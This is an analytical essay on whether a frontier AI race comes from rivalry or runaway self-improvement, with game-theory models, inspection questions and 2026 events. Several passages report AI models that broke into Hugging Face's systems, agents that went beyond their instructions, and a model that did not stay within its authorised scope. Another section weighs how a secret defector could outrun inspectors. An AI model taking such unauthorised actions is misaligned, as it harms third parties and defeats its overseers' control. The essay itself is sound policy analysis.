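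A developer could also try to keep up with a rapid takeoff by spending much more on safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies one company under a regulator that limits how much its customers may lose. Taking compute from customers and using most of it for safety early in the takeoff period lowers the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. Even if they lose 69%, the risk is still 30% if capability research continues at full speed. If the company may also cut capability research, the risk falls to 21% or less. This supports the runaway view's claim that a short takeoff leaves too little time for safety work and that money can only partly make up for the lost time.

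### How much depends on the inputs

All of these numbers are for a hypothetical scenario. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose to put half of their compute into capability research. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever speed impatience and the externality don't explain, even if companies actually hurry because they don't believe the danger is that high.

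The share of the shortfall due to rivalry depends heavily on how dangerous companies believe AI is. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order, with an average of 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, companies would go at least as fast without any contest as they do in the main scenario, because a month of caution would remove so little hazard. Gan notes that the median AI researcher in surveys puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't ask only about a rapid takeoff, so the comparison isn't exact. But if AI company leaders privately agree with the median researcher, this model gives no reason to think that they are hurrying to beat each other.

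The model also fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes companies settle on 50%. A company whose rivals chose 50% would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible. In the 18-month scenario, another month of delay removes 10.8% of hazard through added knowledge and adds 2.6% through longer exposure. In a 9-month takeoff, the same danger occurs in half the time, so the figures are 11.0% and 6.4%, and delay is worth much less. Such short takeoffs are plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps the contest as strong as in the main scenario, companies facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race at the 95% limit. A faster runaway can therefore make the race worse, as the combined view predicts.

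Delay is valuable only if the extra time can be used to improve safety. If safety knowledge didn't accumulate at all, a slower takeoff would just prolong exposure to risk, and companies wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or under a common rule.

Gan's model also fixes the share of compute that goes to safety, whereas Armstrong and colleagues let teams cut safety to win. Customers bring in no money during the takeoff period in Gan's model, so a company free to choose would shift compute from customers to safety research. The model can therefore explain why companies leave themselves too little time for safety work, but not why they devote so little compute to it.

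### Would publishing everything slow the race?

Gan finds that complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every company had to publish its capability findings immediately, a company that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself, so it could never get ahead. It would also bear all the hazard its research added, because all three companies would be moving along the same path. Without these two reasons to hurry, the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule, and research would fall to 0.06% of compute.

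This seems to contradict Burtsev's result that an open field reaches superintelligence sooner than a closed one. The results differ mostly because Burtsev sets research effort in advance, so sharing makes the same effort go further, while Gan lets companies choose their effort. Gan also measures the shared research by the companies' average contribution, so pooling their findings gives them no extra speed. If Gan used the sum of their contributions instead, and the companies never duplicated each other's work, three companies that each kept 50% of their compute on research would finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18. Openness would then make research more powerful but give companies less reason to do it.

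Partial openness could easily speed up AI development. Gan's formula implies that a four-month head start, like that of OpenAI's o1 over DeepSeek's R1, raises a company's chance of winning against two otherwise equal rivals from 33% to 40%. Companies would therefore still have a good reason to race, and each would also benefit from what the others publish. Gan acknowledges that delays, private research and foreign readers would all weaken the result. Complete openness would also make the most dangerous methods available to anyone who wanted them, a risk that the model leaves out.

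### Promises to pause

The companies' behaviour is messier than the model, but it tests some of the same predictions. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied more capable models to stronger safeguards. The policy promised to define the requirements for each level of danger before the company reached the level below. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections for the third level, but it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated". Claude Opus 4 was ready before the rules were, which fits the runaway view's prediction about timing, but the same thing could have happened at a company rushing to beat its rivals.

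Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is much better evidence for the arms-race view. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company's caution now depends on its lead over rivals, which is almost exactly what the arms-race view predicts.

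Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public, filed in October, also suggests that rivalry contributes to the shortfall. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic won't slow down by itself and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If he is right, rivalry is one of Anthropic's reasons for strengthening the feedback loop, and Anthropic is both in an arms race and part of a runaway process. An earlier draft also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. But companies list as many risks as they can in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the prospectus is weaker evidence than the change of policy.

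### Pauses that companies chose themselves

Two AI developers slowed down in 2026, contrary to a simple version of the arms-race view in which no developer will slow down while its rivals are close. One of them, OpenAI, paused some training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, 2026). That pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September.

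OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). It did so even though, in Mowshowitz's judgement, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available that autumn. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of losing overrides everything else.

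But this isn't a very demanding test. The arms-race view is consistent with safety work that also makes a product more attractive, and OpenAI had just had a public scandal over agents that went beyond their instructions. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision probably didn't slow the company much.

Anthropic's delays are harder to explain by commercial interest. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company postponed the initial training of a new flagship model by more than a month to protect the model from theft, and warned investors that such pauses could leave it behind its competitors. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, which may be an extension of the earlier one. He said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment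 standards in place first, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic: Βάζει φρένο στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. The company also moved dozens of people from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards.

Anthropic's six-week delay counts against the strong arms-race view, because the company acted alone and with rivals close behind. It gives some support to the runaway view, since safety work wasn't ready when the next model was due. But six weeks is a small sacrifice. By Gan's formula, a company that arrives six weeks after two otherwise level rivals has a 31% chance of winning instead of 33%. Anthropic's shares rose 8% after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have thought it was giving up the race.

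If one of the three companies alone slowed to the 0.06% research share that Gan's common rule requires, the others would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that bound all three. Even a rule for a whole country can backfire if a foreign follower keeps racing. In one scenario in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a ceiling on monthly risk raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when each month is most dangerous.

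### Can AI do the safety research?

The runaway view's prediction fails if AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open problem in AI safety and let them choose their own hypotheses and experiments. They closed 97% of the performance gap the task measured, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

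The agents' result is impressive, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. According to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, Anthropic acknowledged that the findings didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. So the experiment mainly shows that AI can speed up safety research when it has a score to measure its success, and much of the most important safety work has no such score.

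Human checking may become the limit in any case. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic also said that whether alignment could be solved under full recursive self-improvement was among the things it was "least certain about". On balance this evidence favours the runaway view, though an AI that doubled the speed of safety research would still help a lot. In Gan's model, doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the risk from 75% to 32% if companies keep the same pace. Rivalry would undo some of that gain, because racing companies would speed up until the risk was 44%.

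### What companies spend on safety

Reliable figures for safety spending would make it much easier to choose between the two views, but there are hardly any. Anthropic gave no figure for safety research in its draft prospectus, though it said that such research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. The best figure comes from a company report on one week in July 2026, when about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For comparison, in 2023 OpenAI promised safety research 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

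Soni also gives 12% as safety's share of the research that AI carries out itself, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives 12% as AI-run work's share of all research compute. If Soni is right, safety makes up a larger share of AI-run research at Anthropic than of the company's research as a whole, which would weaken the runaway view. It seems better not to draw conclusions from this figure until someone resolves the discrepancy.

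The 6% is probably too low as a measure of effort. When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. It also said that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A large, well-paid team of interpretability researchers could still use very few chips. Gan's scenario gives safety 5% of all compute and capability research 50%, so safety gets about 9% of research compute. If Anthropic's figure is anywhere near right, Gan isn't assuming unusually careless companies.

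Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, model development, internal use and free users, and the rest to paying customers. Gan estimates that a company with a research share that high could free compute for safety most cheaply by slowing capability research rather than by serving customers less.

One week of measurements can't show whether rivalry keeps the safety share down. Anthropic gives one hint in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it writes that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. This gives the arms-race view some support, but Anthropic doesn't say how large the shift would be, and it has been campaigning for such coordination.

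Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, and a series of them would help test the two explanations. If rivalry causes the shortfall, the safety share should rise and fall with Anthropic's lead. If AI development is a runaway process, the share could stay at 6% while each new model received less safety work, because the models were arriving closer together.

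## Whether rivals can agree to slow down

OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary pauses in 2026 lasted weeks. A company that paused long enough for safety work to catch up would fall much further behind if its rivals carried on, so a long slowdown probably requires an agreement.

An agreement to slow down would need inspectors and penalties if the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it may be enough for each to see what the others are doing. A stag hunt is more likely if a catastrophe would destroy the winner along with everyone else, because winning would then be worth little. If AI research is about to accelerate by itself, as the runaway view suggests, the parties have to agree before it does, and one developer that secretly carried on could gain a great deal in a few months.

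### How belief in the danger changes the game

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer analyses two parties that each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. In the game that Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, sets out, a party gains 1 by starting its own process and nothing from the other's. Each process also does expected damage *r* to both parties. The kind of game depends on *r* and on whether a second process adds to the danger:

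- If the damage adds up, two processes do 2*r*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between one half and 1. Above 1, starting hurts the party that starts, so neither would do it.
- If a second process adds nothing, the game is never a prisoner's dilemma. This would be the case if such processes either always ended humanity or never did. When *r* is above 1, the game is a stag hunt. Neither party wants to be the only one to start, but if the other has started, the danger exists anyway and holding back only gives up the benefit.

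Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between, and then the believed chance of catastrophe can turn one game into the other. Suppose a second process adds half as much danger as the first, and a catastrophe costs each party ten times what its own process is worth. If both parties think that one process has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected damage is 0.8 from one process and 1.2 from two. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's:

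| 8% chance | B holds back | B starts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −0.8, 0.2 |
| **A starts** | 0.2, −0.8 | −0.2, −0.2 |

A does better by starting whatever B does, and so does B, but both would prefer that neither started. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If they think the chance is 15%, the expected damage rises to 1.5 and 2.25:

| 15% chance | B holds back | B starts |
|---|---|---|
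| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1.5, −0.5 |
| **A starts** | −0.5, −1.5 | −1.25, −1.25 |

Now A should hold back if B holds back and start if B starts, as in a stag hunt. With these numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance is between about 7% and 10%, and a stag hunt between 10% and 20%. Below 7%, both parties gain even if they both start. Above 20%, each should hold back whatever the other does.

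Rivals also need less trust in each other to reach an agreement if they think disaster is more likely. A party that puts the chance of disaster at 11% should hold back only if it is more than 82% sure that the other will. At 15%, it only has to be more than one third sure.

Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad outcome of the stag hunt, because not starting seems the natural default. He imagines two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Each lights candles, since the other's candles would burn the house down anyway. He suggests they could only have got there by habit, having always lit candles too small to matter. Similarly, developers are used to everyone pushing ahead, and may expect this to continue even though self-improvement has changed the stakes. If he is right, a public decision to treat self-improvement differently could do a lot of good,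 even without penalties.

But the parties would have to agree on what they were giving up. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. The members also had to ask whether a process counts as self-improvement if people still approve each step. No single action starts recursive self-improvement, though Conitzer notes that people could make it a clear decision by defining a red line. His group's experience suggests that even people who are wary of crossing such a line would find it hard to define.

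### When states would choose a moratorium

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that a moratorium is against every state's interest, even if it would be good for the world. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this with a model of two states that can each race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would be a catastrophe for both. If a state pauses, it avoids this risk if it wins, but it is less likely to win.

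A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe win by its rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs both states *C*. For two equally matched states, the model gives two thresholds:

- A state should pause if its rival pauses when *C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))/0.3 − 1.
- It should pause even if its rival races when *C* ≥ 0.85*W*(*e*^*B* − 1)/0.3 − 1.

*B* measures how much racing improves a state's odds. Putting in the values that Roussel and colleagues use for their charts gives:

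| Winner's advantage | Chance of beating a rival that pauses, by racing | A mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best regardless above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 82% | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 5.9 |
| 1 | 68% | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt. In the top row, a government would pause whatever its rival did if it thought losing control was at least nine times as bad as winning was good. Many people would consider human extinction that bad, though a government that expects to lose everything if its rival wins might not.

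A large lead changes the result. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states behave alike, then for *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader is far enough ahead to be careful, but the follower can win only by taking the risk. When *C* is above 3.6, both pause. So a large American lead could make the United States more willing to slow down and China less so.

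The model probably makes a moratorium look easier than it is. In it, states that pause can still build superintelligence, and the first to succeed faces no risk. This describes slow, perfectly safe development rather than a ban, and a pause that only cut the risk from 15% to 5% would be much less attractive. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see the danger as serious, but their evidence is mostly petitions, opinion polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. This shows growing concern, but not that any government would give up a lead. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition. Still, *The Manhattan Trap* reached a similar conclusion based on the danger of war instead.

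### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In these games each party chooses once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily at less than full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm's capabilities are above the threshold.

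Let α be the percentage by which a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits, and β the smaller percentage by which it lowers its rival's. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. What the firms do then depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Suppose α is 3%, β is 2%, safety advances at half speed, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. (If the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.)

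| Hazard per month | Stable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Racing | Racing together adds 0.5% a month to profits compared with pacing together, which outweighs the danger. |
| 0.5% to 1.5% | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer to pace together, but neither wants to slow down for a rival that never will. |
| Above 1.5% | Pacing | A firm in front gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. |

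In the middle region, pacing can last without a government or a contract to enforce it. Both firms keep level with the safety threshold because each knows that if it sped up, the other would race too. But racing is just as stable there, so firms that already expect each other to race may never stop.

The lowest region is more worrying than a prisoner's dilemma because both firms are better off racing. They have no reason to agree to slow down, even if a 0.4% monthly risk of disaster is far too high for everyone else. Only an outsider such as a government could slow them down. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society.

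Faster safety progress makes pacing more likely. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, both cutoffs would halve, to 0.25% and 0.75%, because a firm that kept to the threshold would give up less. Pacing is also more likely between patient firms if the hazard grows as capabilities move further above the threshold, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later years of a race. But neither change guarantees restraint. When the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms do.

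The firms also have to start slowing down early enough. Suppose the hazard is 1% a month, which is in the middle region, and the firms discount future profits by 2.5% a month. Two firms that are level with each other will then stop and wait for safety research only if they are less than about nine months of full-speed progress above the threshold. The wait can take up to 18 months. If they are further above the threshold, they would lose too much profit by waiting, so they race, although they would have kept to the threshold if they had started there.

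Fudenberg and Koh leave out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. If AI doubled the firms' full speed while safety research kept its old pace, both cutoffs would triple, to 1.5% and 4.5%. At a hazard of 1% a month, racing would then be the only stable outcome. A faster race might also raise the monthly hazard, or AI might speed up safety research too, and either would push the firms back towards pacing. But if safety research falls behind, as the runaway view predicts, firms that could keep an agreement this year might not be able to next year.

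### Who stops first

*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, concerns firms that can stop but not start again. In its model, the danger comes from advancing the technology rather than having it, so the danger ends as soon as both firms stop. Eventually the hazard is so high that a firm would rather stop than pull further ahead of a rival that has stopped. If each firm sees the other's decisions immediately, either can then stop, knowing the other will see this and stop too.

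Poor monitoring puts the first firm to stop at a disadvantage. Its technology stands still while its rival, not knowing that it has stopped, keeps advancing and taking its customers. The danger also continues until the rival finds out. Each firm would therefore rather wait for the other to stop first, which economists call a war of attrition, and both go past the point where they should have stopped. If firms find out quickly when a rival stops, they gain little by waiting, so they don't go far past that point. When the delay in finding out is already short, halving it roughly halves the upper limit on their expected overshoot.

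If firms learn of each other's actions slowly enough, both may race until disaster, each because the other does. But in a numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, this requires an average delay of more than 15 times the expected time to disaster. A fairly crude system of inspection might therefore be enough to prevent such a race, if both firms understand the danger and each knows that the other does.

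They may not know that, however. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If a firm thinks its rival is very unlikely to be rational, the race always ends in disaster. Better monitoring can even do harm. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational:

- If news takes more than about 2.3 times the expected time to disaster, the firms can still agree to stop on a fixed date, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous.
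- If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 times as long, the agreement fails. Waiting for proof is now cheap enough that neither firm stops without it, but news is too slow for either to risk going first.
- If it takes less than about 0.6 times as long, one firm can stop and count on a rational rival to follow soon.

The middle problem disappears at 12% or more. These percentages are so low because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing in this example. Real developers disagree about the danger, so they would probably need much more trust.

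### What inspectors could see

In both models, a firm's capability is a single number that its rival eventually learns. Real AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise.

Chips and power are the easiest things to monitor, because large data centres are hard to hide. Training runs are harder, because an inspector who can see that 100,000 chips are busy must still find out whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Algorithmic progress is the hardest, since a better training method may be only a few pages of code and needn't use more electricity than the old one.

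This matters a lot if the feedback runs through software. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for roughly half of the recent rise in the best models' scores, so a perfectly enforced freeze on training compute might slow progress by only about half at first. A freeze on all AI computing would probably do more, because researchers need chips for experiments. But if the feedback strength were above one, software progress would keep accelerating even though inspectors had accounted for every chip.

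Strong feedback also makes a short period of cheating more valuable. Suppose everyone follows the growth law used earlier and then stops, except for one developer that carries on secretly for three months before inspectors arrive. The table shows how many times as capable as its rivals it becomes:

| Feedback strength | Everyone else stops after 1 year | Everyone else stops after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
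| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 |

Inspections every three months might be good enough if feedback is weak, but not if a runaway is under way.

On the other hand, a secret defector may be weaker than the developers it betrays. In Burtsev's example, two developers' progress was running away only because each learned from the other. If one stopped, the other's gains would fade. So a single defector can break an agreement only if it can sustain runaway progress without rivals to learn from, or if it already has a dangerous system when everyone else stops.

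*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a simpler kind of secrecy, in which rivals learn of a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices. In the example with a hazard of 1% a month, pacing holds if this delay is under about 31 months, but at 0.6% a month the limit is about five months. By these invented numbers, the six weeks that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview to itself wouldn't break an agreement, though feedback within the company could make the delay matter more.

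Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders such as METR who work inside a company and track its unreleased models. This seems the most promising way to monitor algorithmic progress, because evaluators could compare the computing power behind each model with its scores. The United States and China seem unlikely to allow the same thing. While checking that a rival's algorithms were no better than the treaty allowed, an inspector would learn how they worked and could pass that knowledge to their own government.

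### What companies and governments agreed to in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, according to Fudenberg and Koh. This was a sensible request, given how little anyone can verify today, but the tools would only make a limit possible.

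In September Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for slowing capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. We can't infer much from these statements about what their companies would do. In the 15% example above, a developer that starts loses 1.25 if its rival also starts, but only 0.5 if its rival holds back. Even a company that had decided to race would therefore have a reason to encourage its rivals to slow down. Some critics also suspect the motives behind such calls. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established companies.

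A promise to let outsiders in is more informative, because a company that planned to cheat would have more to lose by making it. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to stay below a particular speed, but if both keep their word, each will have a better idea of whether the other is racing.

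The voluntary White House accord doesn't limit how fast AI is developed either, and Gan points out that its audits leave the reward for being first unchanged. If rivals later agreed to a limit, auditors could still help by checking whether they kept to it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't think the industry needed to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns. A month earlier he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall et al.). His position is a practical problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, since an agreement between them would give Meta a chance to catch up.

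The US and Chinese governments have agreed mostly to talk. At a summit in September they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

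Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't take major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate on keeping AI under human control, and that Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The military understanding is the closest the two governments have come to a limit on AI, but it covers only how armies use AI and not how fast anyone develops it. The chip restrictions do slow China down, but China hasn't agreed to them and gets nothing in return.

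Trump ruled out anything stronger on the same day. He told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to be careful with its "bad elements".

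If Trump means this, better verification alone won't bring him to an agreement. In the worked example, someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% gains by starting even if the rival starts too, and so has no reason to want a deal, however easy it would be to check. The September dialogue has modest terms, but it could matter more if shared tests or a serious incident changed either government's estimate of the danger. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, which would leave some time for this. The two presidents' next chance to discuss it is in December, when they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
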